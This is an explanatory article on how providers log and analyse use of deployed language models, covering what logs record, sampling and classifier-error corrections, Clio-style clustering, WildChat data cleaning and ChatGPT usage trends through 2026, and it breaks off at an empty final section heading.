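# Usage Logging of Deployed Language Models: Patterns of Use, Intent and Privacy

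## What usage logs record and which questions they can answer

A large language model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is a computer program that writes text in reply to text. The company that runs the model, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, is called the provider. Providers keep usage logs, which record what users type, what the model answers, and details such as the time, the account and any actions the model took. They analyse these logs, mostly by machine, to learn what people use the models for and to catch people who misuse them. *Research and Methodological Foundations of Transaction Log Analysis* (Jansen, Taksa and Spink, 2009) traces the study of similar records back to 1967, long before these models existed.

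### One request and its record

Suppose that someone opens a chat app on a Tuesday evening and types, "Which common medicines are dangerous with grapefruit juice?" The model searches the web and writes an answer that names several drugs. The user presses the thumbs-up button and closes the app. The provider's log may then hold the following, with invented values:

| Part of the record | What it might hold for this request | Kind of data |
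|---|---|---|
| Text | The question, the answer, and any standing instructions that the app's maker placed before the question | Content |
| Tool calls | The search terms that the model sent out and the pages that came back | Mostly content |
| Time | 21:40, with the user's time zone | Metadata |
| Account and device | Account number, email address, type of phone, internet address | Metadata |
| Model version | The exact release of the model that answered | Metadata |
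| Safety scores | "Self-harm: low", "poisoning: low" | Metadata that a program derived from the content |
| Feedback | One thumbs-up | Metadata, unless the user adds a written comment |

Providers' public documents confirm most of these entries. OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) lists prompts and uploaded files, account details, the internet address, the date and time of each request, the features a person uses and any feedback they submit. It has no separate entry for the model version, tool calls or safety scores. OpenAI's developer documentation covers some of the rest. A request from a developer's program names the model it is meant for, and the logs OpenAI keeps to spot abuse may include the outputs of classifiers. A classifier is a program, often itself a language model, that assigns a message or conversation to a category. Microsoft, which offers OpenAI's models through its Azure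 cloud service, describes classifiers that check both prompts and answers for several categories of harm and give each a severity level, called a "safety score" here.

Content is what the user and the model exchanged, and metadata is information about the exchange. OpenAI's developer documentation makes roughly this distinction, with a category of "system data" for account, usage and billing information that contains no customer content. The distinction is not always clean, because a high safety score for self-harm reveals something intimate about the user even though it contains none of their words. Scores can also be kept longer than the text. When Anthropic's automated systems flag a chat as a violation of its rules, the company may keep the chat for up to two years and the scores for up to seven, according to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* An analyst who reviews such a case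 after three years may have the scores but not the conversation needed to check them.

Some of the metadata is telemetry, data that a product automatically collects and sends to its maker while people use it. A phone app might report its own version, a crash, or a button tap. Logs recorded on the user's device and logs recorded on the provider's servers are both incomplete. Dumais, Jeffries and colleagues (2013) explain in *Understanding User Behavior Through Log Data and Analysis* that a server may not receive full information about an operation that the user broke off, while software on the device cannot record events that never reach it. In one of their examples, a person visits three web pages, the third by pressing "back". The browser shows its saved copy of that page, so the server logs only two visits. In the grapefruit case, the server log shows that the answer was sent, but not whether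 the user read past the first line or phoned a pharmacist afterwards.

The record also depends on how a request reaches the provider. Besides the chat product, most providers offer an application programming interface, or API, through which another company's program can send requests to the model. If a pharmacy chain built its own assistant this way, the same grapefruit question would reach the provider under the pharmacy's account, perhaps alongside those of thousands of other customers and with nothing to show who typed it. API traffic is also subject to different rules. Separate agreements, rather than OpenAI's privacy policy, cover content that the company handles for API customers. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs of API traffic for up to 30 days, but it lets approved customers have their content left out of them. If the model calls a tool that a third company runs, that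 company's policies cover the data the model sends there, so the provider may not control part of the record. Anthropic may anonymise a business customer's data for research only where the contract permits it. Anyone reporting a figure for "use of the model" therefore needs to state whether it covers the chat product, the API or both.

### What people do, how they do it, and why

Researchers in human–computer interaction, the study of how people use computers, worked out what such records are good for well before chatbots existed. Jansen and colleagues classify logs as trace data, which people leave behind while doing something else, without a researcher present. Researchers can read from the trace what people did (asked about grapefruit and medicines) and how they did it (on a phone, in one message, late in the evening), but why they did it is a separate question. The user might take a drug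 for cholesterol or look after a parent who does. A nursing student could type the same words before an exam, and so could a crime novelist or, very rarely, someone who means to hurt a relative. A user's intent is the purpose of the request. It is distinct from the type of help requested, which in all of these cases is information about drug interactions.

Rose and Levinson observed in *Understanding User Goals in Web Search* (2004) that earlier research had covered how people search the web and what they search for, "but not why they are searching". They sorted queries by hand according to the goal behind them. But three Google researchers, Grimes, Tang and Russell, wrote in *Query Logs Alone are not Enough* (2007) that a log can show only "the how and the what, rather than the why", and that an analyst who infers a goal from a sequence of queries is "making up a story".

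One team tried to sort the 50 most popular queries into two broad types, searches for a particular site and searches for information, but had enough data to classify only 20. Another team tried to predict from users' behaviour whether a search session had satisfied them. Its model was correct up to 74% of the time, against about 56% for a simple baseline, but it relied on users' ratings of individual results. Without those ratings, accuracy dropped to 60%, so most of the improvement over the baseline came from the ratings.

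Despite these limits, logs have advantages over other sources. Dumais and colleagues, who worked at Google and Microsoft, compare them with laboratory studies, where people carry out tasks under observation, and field studies, where a researcher observes people in their own surroundings. Those methods typically reach tens or hundreds of people, while a log study can cover tens or hundreds of millions. This scale makes rare behaviour measurable. If fewer than one person in a hundred clicks on a banner advertisement, observing enough clicks in a laboratory would take enormous effort, but a web log contains millions. Logs also record what people do when no researcher is watching. Early search logs showed that searches for pornography were common, which participants seldom reveal in a laboratory. Log studies have also contradicted specialists' expectations. Librarians wrote long queries full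 of special operators, so it was a surprise when an early study of web search found that queries averaged 2.35 words.

The same chapter also describes the weaknesses of logs. The people in a log chose to use the system, so they are not a random sample. Researchers did not assign their tasks, and the log does not record their motives, success or satisfaction. A person who leaves a page of search results without clicking may have given up, or may have read the answer on the page. Logs also record only what the existing product allows people to do. If few people search for old posts on a social network, they may not want them, or the search box may return only recent ones.

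One of the chapter's examples shows that a plausible guess can be badly wrong. An office communication system displayed whether each worker was free or busy, and its logs showed that people were significantly more likely to answer the phone when their status read "busy". The logs did not record why, so the researchers ran a survey. They found that busy people took a call as a sign of importance, because the caller had chosen to ring them instead of sending an email.

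### Google Flu Trends

The best-known case of a log misread in this way is Google Flu Trends, a service that estimated how much influenza was in the population from the searches people typed. The idea persuaded specialists such as Dumais and colleagues, who still cite the underlying research as a success in the April 2013 version of their chapter. They write that search logs could track the strength of seasonal flu with a lag of one day, while the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention typically took one to two weeks to report.

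In 2013 the service overestimated the number of flu cases. Google's *ESM Versus Logs* attributes this to heavy news coverage of flu, which led people to search for the keywords that had earlier signalled illness. The method relied on the relationship between the number of flu searches and the number of sick people in past winters, which held only while people's reasons for searching stayed much the same. When the news prompted healthy people to search for the same words, the log correctly recorded the additional searches, and the estimate of illness rose with them.

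A larger log would not have helped. Dumais and colleagues point out that random noise tends to even out over many observations when it has no systematic relation to what is being measured. News coverage, however, influences many people in the same way at once, most strongly when flu is already on the public's mind. Correcting for this requires a different kind of evidence. Google runs a yearly study using experience sampling, in which users report their needs and circumstances throughout the day.

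Chat logs contain more context than search logs because people often explain their situation to a chatbot at length. An analyst learns much more about a user's situation from "my father takes a drug for cholesterol" than from "grapefruit statins". But chat logs contain only the explanations that users chose to type, and many requests come with none.

### Describing a population and finding an account

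Providers use logs to describe a population of users, for example by measuring what share of conversations concern medicine and whether that share is growing. They also use logs to find accounts that break their rules. OpenAI's privacy policy provides for both uses. The company aggregates personal data, or removes identifying details from it, to analyse how people use its services, and it monitors content to prevent fraud, illegal activity and misuse.

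To describe a population, an analyst needs a representative sample of conversations. The grapefruit question adds one to the count of conversations about drug interactions, whoever asked it. Since one heavy user can produce hundreds of conversations, it is useful to link those from the same person, but an arbitrary number can do this in place of a name. Grimes and colleagues argued that keeping only aggregate statistics and discarding the individual records removes much of the privacy risk in search logs.

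To find accounts that break the rules, an analyst has to search every conversation, because a sample of one in a hundred would miss about 99 in every hundred violations. The conversations also have to stay in order and linked to their accounts. Suppose that the grapefruit user comes back to ask which medicines have no taste, and the next day asks how small a dose would endanger a frail adult. Each question alone is ordinary pharmacology, but the sequence might worry a reviewer, although a novelist could ask the same questions. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) justifies new monitoring tools on the grounds that harmful intentions often become clear only across several interactions, and that some users spread their activity over several accounts or disguise it as routine research. People who know that a system reacts to their logged activity have a motive to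 shape that activity. Search engines faced this problem early, when spammers repeatedly clicked on their own results to raise their rankings.

The protections differ for the same reason. In a population study, the main danger is that somebody recognises a person in the results, which the provider can make less likely by removing identities and publishing figures only for large groups. These steps are not enough when the purpose is to act against one account, because the provider must eventually know which account it is. Under an earlier version of Anthropic's *Privacy Policy*, aggregate analysis of user behaviour did not identify individuals, but content that the company had flagged and separated from the user's identity could be linked to it again to enforce the rules. When enforcing rules, the provider protects users by limiting who may read their conversations and on what grounds. In the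 system that OpenAI previewed in August 2026 for certain business customers, automated software examines linked conversations, and OpenAI's staff receive only the type and severity of an alert.

A classifier's mistakes also have different consequences for population studies than for decisions about individual accounts. A false positive is a harmless conversation that the classifier flags as harmful. The share of flags that are false depends heavily on the base rate, which is how common harmful conversations are in the whole population. Suppose, for illustration, that one conversation in 10,000 seeks help with poisoning somebody, and that a classifier catches every such conversation but also wrongly flags one harmless conversation in a hundred. Out of a million conversations, it will flag the 100 harmful ones and 9,999 harmless ones, so the raw count would overstate misuse about a hundredfold.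 Analysts studying the population can check a sample of the flagged conversations by hand, estimate the error and correct the total. But correcting the total leaves the 9,999 harmless conversations flagged. If the provider suspends accounts based on the flag alone, about 99 of every 100 conversations that lead to a suspension will have been harmless.

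## From raw conversations to measured patterns

Suppose a provider wants to report what share of its chatbot's use concerns programming. Nobody can read millions of conversations, so an analyst draws a sample, has a program sort it into categories, and counts what falls into each. The percentage depends on whose conversations are in the sample and on whether the analyst counts conversations, messages or people. The sorting program also makes mistakes, which the analyst can partly correct.

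### Who is in the sample

OpenAI publishes regular statistics on ChatGPT under the name Signals. According to OpenAI's *Download data and methodology*, the sample excludes enterprise customers, people who have opted out of having their messages used to train models, and users who give an age under 18. It also excludes deleted conversations and everything from deactivated or banned accounts.

These omissions bias the results in different directions. OpenAI warns that leaving out enterprise customers probably understates business use. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), which covers messages up to September 2026, extends the warning to technical use, because the sample also excludes Codex, the company's coding agent. The effects of the other omissions are partly guesswork. Leaving out minors presumably lowers the share of homework, although minors who lie about their age stay in the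 sample. People probably delete conversations that embarrass them, so the sample likely understates sensitive subjects. Excluding banned accounts makes the sample a poor basis for measuring misuse, because it removes the users OpenAI caught.

Omitting conversations from a sample causes an error equal to the share omitted multiplied by the difference between the omitted conversations and the rest. If 6% of the sampled conversations concern health, but one conversation in five is omitted and 12% of those concern health, the true figure is 7.2%. The analyst usually knows the share omitted, because the provider can count those conversations. The difference is harder to find out, because conversations are often omitted on the grounds that nobody is allowed to analyse them.

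Anthropic's samples have similar gaps. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the company's system for summarising usage in aggregate, since renamed Anthropic Insights. The paper's results cover individual users of Claude.ai, the company's chat product, and exclude business and API customers. In 2026 Anthropic ran the system for researchers at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), each group received results from about 250,000 conversations held in April and May 2026. Stanford's and Oxford's came from Claude.ai, while METR's came from Claude Code, a programming tool, and only from consumers who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data to improve its models. If METR's results differ from Stanford's, the cause could be the product or the kind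 of person who agrees to share data.

Researchers can study business customers separately. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) links ChatGPT Enterprise accounts to workers' roles, classifications of their tasks and the finances of publicly traded companies. One of its samples covers more than 1,500 organisations and 17 million messages. To get a single figure for consumers and businesses together, an analyst would have to weight each group by its total traffic, because pooling the two samples would weight the groups by sample size instead.

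### Conversations, messages or people

Suppose 10 out of 100 conversations are about coding. Each coding conversation has 20 messages, because the user keeps returning with new errors, and each of the other 90 has two. Coding then makes up 10% of conversations but 53% of messages (200 of 380).

Both figures are correct. The share of conversations better reflects how often people ask a chatbot for help with code, while the share of messages is closer to how much of the exchange is about code. Counting users can give a third figure. If the 100 conversations came from 60 people and one programmer had all 10 coding conversations, fewer than 2% of users asked about code.

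OpenAI has used two of these methods. *How People Use ChatGPT*, published in 2025, sampled conversations at random and then picked one message from each. Long conversations were no more likely to be selected than short ones, so coding would make up about 10% of the sample in the example above. Signals samples messages uniformly, so coding would make up about 53%. OpenAI notes that the change causes some variation in the reported shares. A reader comparing figures from the two could therefore mistake a change in method for a change in what people do.

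Many messages are hard to classify when sampled singly because they mean little on their own. "Yes, the second one" could be about any topic. Whole conversations provide more context, but some people keep one conversation going for months and use it for all kinds of tasks. As a compromise, OpenAI classifies one message and gives the classifier up to 10 earlier messages as context, with each message cut to 5,000 characters.

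The logging system may also keep a larger share of messages on some days than on others. If it kept one message in 100 on Monday and one in 200 on Tuesday, a raw count would underrepresent Tuesday by half. Analysts can correct this by giving each of Tuesday's messages twice the weight. In the first data dictionary for Signals, OpenAI describes such weights for each day and reports that none exceeds 1.5, so the adjustment is small.

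Random error matters more for small groups. Signals samples 100,000 messages a month. If 5% of them concern some topic, the true share among all eligible messages very probably lies between 4.9% and 5.1%. If only 500 of the sampled messages come from a particular US state and 5% of those concern the topic, the true share for that state could easily be anywhere from 3% to 7%. OpenAI cautions that its state-level figures are more variable for this reason. A larger sample would narrow these ranges but would not correct for the people missing from it.

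Some questions need a sample of people from the start. To find out whether individuals change how they use a chatbot over time, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) studied use of Microsoft's Bing Copilot between April and September 2024. Most people used it on only a few days, so a simple random sample would have contained very few heavy users. Hicke and Tomlinson instead drew about 250 users who had been active on one day, about 250 who had been active on two, and so on up to 50 or more, for a total of 11,905 people. This sample had far too many heavy users to represent Copilot's traffic, so they drew a separate sample of about 1,000 conversations a day for that purpose.

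The second sample showed clear changes in use over the six months. Hicke and Tomlinson followed individual users in the first sample and found that most of the change came from new users with different habits. Samples of unlinked conversations could not have shown whether new users had arrived or existing users had changed their habits.

### Cleaning a public set of conversations

Outside researchers seldom have access to a provider's logs, so many use WildChat. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (*WildChat*, 2024) built it by offering free access to ChatGPT to anyone who agreed to let them collect the conversations anonymously. The first version held a million conversations. Providers use it too, because their staff may read it freely. OpenAI tested its classifiers on it, and Anthropic's outside partners tried out their questions on it before the company ran them on Claude users' data.

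WildChat has no user accounts, but it contains a hash of each internet address, a code that replaces the address and is the same every time that address appears. Hicke and Tomlinson used these codes to link conversations in WildChat-4.8M, a later and larger release. This method can mistakenly count someone who switches from a home connection to mobile data as two users, or a whole university behind one address as a single, very busy user.

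To remove shared connections, Hicke and Tomlinson dropped every address that appeared with more than three countries, states or languages. They also dropped any address with more than 161 conversations. These filters removed only 3,099 addresses, fewer than one in 500, but those addresses accounted for 677,000 conversations, about a fifth of the total. About 2.5 million conversations from 1.8 million addresses remained, fewer than one and a half per address. With so few conversations per address to link, results about individual users are much weaker than in the Copilot data, where account logins and cookies identify people.

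In the later months, the number of conversations per day rose sharply, and many of them began with an identical long block of text. Hicke and Tomlinson called a conversation "templated" if at least 100 conversations shared its first 500 characters, and 39% of the dataset met that definition. The most common template, with about 200,000 conversations, set up a playful character for a group chat in an online game. Others were requests to label names in financial text or to judge whether a passage was a job advertisement. These conversations appear to come from programs that used the free chatbot in place of a paid API, so counting them as ordinary use would overstate people's interest in topics such as job advertisements.

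Hicke and Tomlinson dealt with this by using only conversations from before September 2024. They kept the remaining templated conversations and reported that removing them made no significant difference to the trends they observed. There is some reason to keep them, since the second most common template may well be a popular prompt that many people copied. It accounts for about 146,000 conversations, asks for prompts for the image generator Midjourney, and is the only one of the top ten that did not arrive in a sudden burst after the cutoff.

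*Trust No Bot* (2024), by Niloofar Mireshghallah and colleagues, studies the personal details that people disclose to chatbots and cleans the same source much more aggressively. The researchers kept one English-language conversation per address. They discarded conversations in which the user wrote fewer than 20 characters in total or whose first 20 characters duplicated another's. Keeping one conversation per address stops heavy users from dominating, but it also makes the unit of analysis roughly a person rather than a conversation. The duplicate rule can remove unrelated conversations. "Can you help me with" is exactly 20 characters long, so two strangers who open with those words would count as duplicates. The researchers also sorted a sample without the address and duplicate filters so that readers could compare the results with and without them.

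WildChat's users are not typical, and cleaning the data cannot change that. Among people who were active on 10 days or fewer, programming made up 14.5% of use in WildChat and 5.1% in Bing Copilot, while creative writing made up 21.6% in WildChat and 3.5% in Copilot. Hicke and Tomlinson also compared the overall mix of subjects using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure that is zero when two mixes are identical. WildChat was closer to Copilot's most active users, with a divergence of 0.19, than to its occasional users, with a divergence of 0.28. They suspect that much of this is because people reached WildChat's free chatbot through Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models that attracts enthusiasts.

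### Sorting into fixed categories

After choosing a sample, an analyst can list categories and have a classifier assign each message to one of them. *How People Use ChatGPT*, an OpenAI study by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), removes personal details from the messages and then applies five classifiers built on language models. They cover whether a message relates to work, what its topic is, whether the user is asking, doing or expressing, which work activity it involves, and how well the interaction went. The study takes its list of work activities from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, and extends it to 333 categories, such as "Resolve computer problems" and "Operate pumping systems or equipment".

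OpenAI has published the instructions it gives the classifiers, so anyone can try them on an example. The work classifier must answer either 1 (likely part of work) or 0 (likely not). It would probably give the question about medicines and grapefruit juice a 0, which would be wrong if a nurse typed it during a shift. Another classifier sorts messages into "asking" (requests for information or advice), "doing" (requests for the model to produce something) and "expressing" (neither). The grapefruit question is clearly "asking".

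The topic of the grapefruit question is less clear. The classifier chooses among 24 labels, which OpenAI then combines into seven groups. The question could reasonably go under specific information, which belongs to "Seeking information", or under health and self-care, which belongs to "Practical guidance". The published totals for both groups therefore depend on a choice that careful readers might make differently.

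To find out how often a classifier is right, researchers compare its labels with those of people who have read the same text. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa, which counts only the agreement beyond what chance would produce. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Hicke and Tomlinson's own check shows why the adjustment is needed. They each read a set of WildChat conversations and marked whether the chatbot had completed, partly completed or not completed the user's task. They agreed on 62% of the conversations, but both used "completed" so often that chance alone would have produced agreement of about 49%, so kappa was only 0.25.

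The classifier agreed with one of them on 52% of the conversations and with the other on 39%. These figures somewhat understate typical agreement, because the set contained equal numbers of conversations the classifier had marked as completed, partly completed and not completed, whereas completed ones are far more common in practice. After reweighting for this, Hicke and Tomlinson estimated agreement of 72% and 81%.

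Many of the disagreements came from conversations in which the user typed only "Hi" and the chatbot asked how it could help. One reader counted this as a completed task, while the other saw no task to complete. The classifier tended to mark such conversations as incomplete, so a low completion rate could simply mean that many users had nothing definite in mind. Hicke and Tomlinson therefore treated their measure as a rough indicator of how concrete the user's task was.

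The ChatGPT study faced the same difficulty. Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, a blogger's critique of the study's methods, reports that the researchers validated the classifiers on only 149 WildChat conversations. Human readers agreed only moderately on topic (kappa 0.46) and barely at all on the quality of the interaction (0.13). When people disagree this much, there is no settled answer to check the classifier against, even with a larger test set.

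The critique is less convincing about casual closing remarks. The study classifies a randomly chosen message, so a closing "thanks" counts as non-work only if it is the message chosen. The critique's author tested a conversation that was entirely about work except for a casual remark at the end, got a 0 (not work), and concluded that the whole conversation had been misclassified.

The choice of WildChat for validation is a more serious concern. OpenAI's researchers used it because they had promised not to read users' messages, and protecting privacy is worthwhile. But this meant they measured the classifiers' accuracy on a population with unusually many programmers and fiction writers, then applied the classifiers to a broader population.

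### Correcting for classifier errors

If an analyst knows how often a classifier errs, arithmetic can remove much of the effect on a total. Two numbers are needed. Sensitivity is the share of conversations truly in a category that the classifier puts there, and specificity is the share of conversations outside the category that it correctly keeps out. The conversations that the classifier places in the category are a mixture of correct catches and false positives:

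observed share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

Solving this for the true share gives a formula that epidemiologists also use to correct the results of screening tests:

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a classifier with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.98 labels 5% of conversations "legal advice". The true share is (0.05 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02), or about 3.4%. Of 100,000 conversations, about 3,410 concern legal advice, and the classifier finds about 3,070 of them. It also wrongly adds 2% of the remaining 96,590, or about 1,930, which brings the total to about 5,000.

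For a rare category, specificity matters much more than sensitivity, because false positives can swamp the real cases, as in the earlier poisoning example:

| Specificity | True share when the observed share is 5% and sensitivity is 0.90 |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 4.5% |
| 0.98 | 3.4% |
| 0.97 | 2.3% |
| 0.95 | 0% |

With a specificity of 0.95, false positives alone would account for the entire 5%.

This makes small validation sets a problem. Suppose researchers check 140 conversations that are not about legal advice and find that the classifier wrongly included three. Their best estimate of specificity is 0.98, but with so few errors the real value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.94 to 0.99. The corrected share could then be anything from zero to nearly 5%. The correction is only as accurate as the estimated error rates, and a few hundred hand-labelled conversations are often too few to estimate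 them well for a rare category.

In a 2026 study of users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, also titled *How People Use ChatGPT*, one researcher labelled 194 conversations by hand without seeing the classifier's answers. The classifier did well on "asking" and "doing". It found 78% of the conversations that the researcher labelled "expressing", but the researcher agreed with only 35% of its "expressing" labels. In this set, the classifier therefore reported more than twice as many "expressing" conversations as the researcher did (0.78 / 0.35 ≈ 2.2). A headline figure for how many people use ChatGPT to express themselves would have been too high by the same factor. The check is limited because a single person supplied the correct answers and read the Urdu and Portuguese conversations in English translation.

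Constant errors distort trends less. If sensitivity and specificity stay the same from one month to the next, the observed change equals the true change multiplied by (sensitivity + specificity − 1), which is 0.88 in the example above. The classifier therefore makes a real trend look slightly smaller but cannot create a false one. The blogger suggested that classification bias might explain the ChatGPT study's finding that the non-work share of messages had risen from 53% to more than 70%. Classification errors could have produced that rise only if they changed over time, for instance because newer users wrote shorter messages with fewer hints about their jobs. Comparisons between countries need the same caution, because a classifier may be less accurate in one language than in another.

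### Letting the categories emerge: Clio

With a fixed set of categories, researchers can count only the uses they thought to list. If users began asking a chatbot to interpret their dreams and the list had no such category, those conversations would be classified as "other". Tamkin and colleagues designed Clio to find categories that nobody had anticipated.

Clio starts by answering a set of questions, which Anthropic calls facets, about every conversation in a sample. Ordinary code can compute some facets, such as the number of messages. For others, such as "What task is the model being asked to perform?", a language model reads the conversation and writes a short answer. For the grapefruit question, the answer might be "Explain which common medicines interact with grapefruit juice". The model's instructions are to leave out private details.

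The system then converts each answer into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents the text's meaning. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists, which can be pictured as nearby points in space. "Explain grapefruit interactions" would be close to "Check whether two painkillers are safe together", though they share almost no words, and far from "Fix a web page layout".

Next, a standard method called k-means groups the points into clusters. It starts with a chosen number of centres, *k*, and assigns each point to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average position of its points, reassigns the points, and repeats until little changes. Each round reduces the total squared distance between the points and their centres. The method always produces *k* clusters, whether or not the conversations naturally form that many groups. With a small *k*, the grapefruit conversation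 might end up in a broad cluster about medicines, while a larger *k* could give drug interactions their own cluster.

Next, a language model looks at examples from each cluster and writes a title and a summary. Because a large sample can yield thousands of clusters, Clio then groups them into a hierarchy, again by combining k-means with instructions to a language model. The top level has a few dozen broad headings. One of them, on explaining science and conducting academic research, contains a narrower cluster on cancer immunology. Analysts explore the hierarchy as a tree or as a map, which they can colour by another facet, for example to see where the deployed model most often refused to help.

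Such a system is hard to test because real conversations come without a list of correct clusters. Tamkin and colleagues therefore tested Clio on artificial conversations whose categories they already knew. They divided broad categories into narrower ones and generated 19,476 conversations in several languages to fit them. Clio received only the conversations, built its own narrow clusters, and assigned these to the broad categories. It placed 94% of the conversations correctly, compared with 5% for random guessing.

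That is strong evidence that the steps work together as intended. However, the test was easier than real use in one respect, because each artificial conversation was written to fit a single category, whereas a real user may ask about grapefruit, then about a train timetable, and then for a birthday poem. Tamkin and colleagues also checked results by hand and found that about 3% of conversations did not clearly match their cluster's description.

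Tamkin and colleagues estimated that processing 100,000 conversations with this method costs $48.81, about a twentieth of a cent each. A person who spent one minute on each conversation would need more than 1,600 hours. At that price, an analyst can afford to rerun the whole analysis with a reworded question, which is worth doing because the wording strongly affects the results.

### Misreading clusters

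By August 2026, Anthropic had worked with outside researchers enough to publish guidance on how clusters can mislead. Its general advice is to treat cluster names and descriptions as Claude's interpretations of the conversations, not as measurements.

A common mistake is to ask a question about something most conversations don't mention. Anthropic's example is a facet about the user's attitude to running. Claude will supply an attitude for every conversation, and might conclude that someone who wants book recommendations dislikes running because they prefer to sit still. The consequences are worse when the question is about harm. If a researcher asks what the assistant did wrong in each conversation, Claude will find some fault in all of them, and the product will seem to fail constantly when the results are clustered. Anthropic recommends including an explicit option such as "nothing notable",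 or first using a separate classifier to pick out the conversations with a problem. Fixed categories can have the same weakness. OpenAI's work classifier, unlike its topic classifier, has no "unclear" option, so it must output 1 or 0 even when a message contains no clue.

Descriptions also tend to make conversations sound more harmful than they are. The instructions for naming clusters slightly favour names that clearly describe harmful behaviour, so that bland titles do not obscure real dangers. Claude is also inclined to mention a problem when asked to look for one. As a result, ordinary legal guidance may appear as "uncredentialed legal advice", and a correct answer without caveats as "overconfidence". The name often reflects the most worrying conversations in a cluster, so a typical one may be much milder. This is acceptable for a safety team deciding where to look, but a journalist or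 regulator who reads the names as findings will overestimate the harm.

The size of a cluster is unreliable as well. Claude may describe the same activity differently across conversations, which can split a topic across several clusters. Several small topics can also end up in one cluster. Anthropic merges clusters that fall below its aggregation threshold, the minimum number of accounts and conversations a cluster needs to be reported, so a published cluster may combine unrelated activities. Two runs on the same conversations will also produce different clusters, so a drop in "drug interactions" from 2% of conversations in one run to 1.4% in the next does not necessarily mean that people's behaviour changed.

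Conversations that cover several topics add to the uncertainty. Anthropic estimated in May 2026 that they make up about 10% of Claude.ai conversations. Each conversation goes into only one cluster, so subjects that people tend to raise in passing are likely to be undercounted.

Anthropic recommends using a classifier with fixed categories to measure how common something is, then clustering to show what each category contains. Its system supports both, since a facet can be multiple-choice or open-ended. An analyst interested in medicines could have the classifier label every conversation as about medicines or not, check a few hundred labels by hand, and correct the total. Clustering the conversations about medicines would then show whether people mostly ask about side effects, prices or interactions with food.

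The published accuracy figures cover only facets about a conversation's topic. Anthropic did not validate facets that ask Claude to judge a user's emotional state or a model's behaviour, and it tells researchers not to cite the published figures in support of them. This is a large gap because some of the most interesting questions depend on such judgements, including whether users become frustrated and whether the assistant ever disagrees with them. Hicke and Tomlinson's trouble labelling completed tasks suggests that these judgements can be hard even for two people who have agreed on the labels in advance.

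A trial run on public data can catch some of these problems early. The researchers at Stanford, Oxford and METR saw results from WildChat and could revise their questions before Anthropic applied them to its own users. Anthropic still withdrew one of Oxford's facets after the full run, because it strongly suspected that a badly phrased question had produced misleading descriptions.

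## What the logs show about how people use language models

About two thirds of the messages that adults send from personal ChatGPT accounts are unrelated to work, up from just under half in July 2024. These figures come from *OpenAI Signals v3.0* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), released on 26 October 2026, which covers messages sent up to September 2026. The data include the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans, which individuals generally manage themselves, and exclude enterprise accounts and Codex. OpenAI now samples one million messages a month, up from 100,000 in the first release, so random sampling error in the worldwide shares is about a tenth of a percentage point.

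### ChatGPT from July 2024 to September 2026

Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, went through all 24 spreadsheets in the release for PPC Land, a marketing news site. The main changes are these:

| Share of messages from personal accounts | July 2024 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Related to work | 51.6% | 32.2% |
| Practical guidance (how-to advice, tutoring, ideas, health and fitness) | 26.1% | 28.1% |
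| Writing (including editing and translation) | 34.1% | 21.4% |
| Technical help (programming, maths, data analysis) | 13.5% | 4.6% |
| Multimedia (images and other media) | 2.0% | 8.8% |
| Sent by users aged 18 to 24 | 39.3% | 30.6% |
| Sent by users aged 65 or over | 0.9% | 2.7% |
| Sent by users with typically feminine first names | 42.2% | 51.8% |

Practical guidance has been the largest topic every month since March 2025. *ChatGPT Data* (Southern, 2026) puts information-seeking at about one message in five, about the same share as writing. The figures on names stand in for gender, which OpenAI does not ask about, and exclude users whose names are not typical of either sex.

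People are more than twice as likely at work as outside it to have ChatGPT produce something, such as code or an edited text (OpenAI, 2026, *From asking to doing*). Outside work, they mostly ask for information or advice. In the United States, making decisions was the most common work activity, at 21.6% of work requests (Rijo, 2026, *Americans use ChatGPT at work most to make decisions*). Requests for advice rose from 5.5% to 9.0% of US work use in a year. In September 2026, about three quarters of messages on the Free plan were unrelated to work, compared with 57.6% on Go, a low-cost paid plan (Rijo, 2026, *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot*).

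OpenAI ranks countries by messages per person. The Dominican Republic and Haiti each gained nine places in the first quarter of 2026, and Peru, Uruguay and Costa Rica climbed furthest in the second. Because ranks are relative, a country can climb when those near it grow more slowly. Users over 35 sent a growing share of messages in almost every country, and in France and Czechia their share rose by more than ten percentage points in a year. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that by June 2026, more than half of active users wrote mainly in a language other than English.

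Multimedia is the fastest-growing topic. It rose above one in ten messages in Brazil and Colombia in the second quarter of 2026, after OpenAI released a new image model in April. The label gives little detail about what people make, but Google has looked more closely at images in its own chatbot, Gemini. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM image generation* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) covers 2.1 million conversations from the first quarter of 2026 in which people used Google's Nano Banana image models. Software sorted the conversations into clusters, so nobody had to look at an image or a prompt. The researchers kept 375 clusters on social and viral trends, 191 on branding and marketing, 135 on product pictures for online shops, 66 on architecture and interiors, and 64 on educational and technical graphics.

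Of the 831 clusters, 375 are social, but the social share of image use may not be 45%, because clusters differ in size and the researchers had discarded conversations whose purpose was unclear. They also kept only the recreational clusters that matched trends they had already found in the press, on social media and in blogs, so a person who makes pictures for a private hobby could easily be missing. The study is better suited to comparing how people go about each kind of task. The team scored the conversations on 21 yes-or-no features, such as whether the user asked to change a background, remove a person or make a small correction to the previous attempt.

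### Joining the old figures to the new

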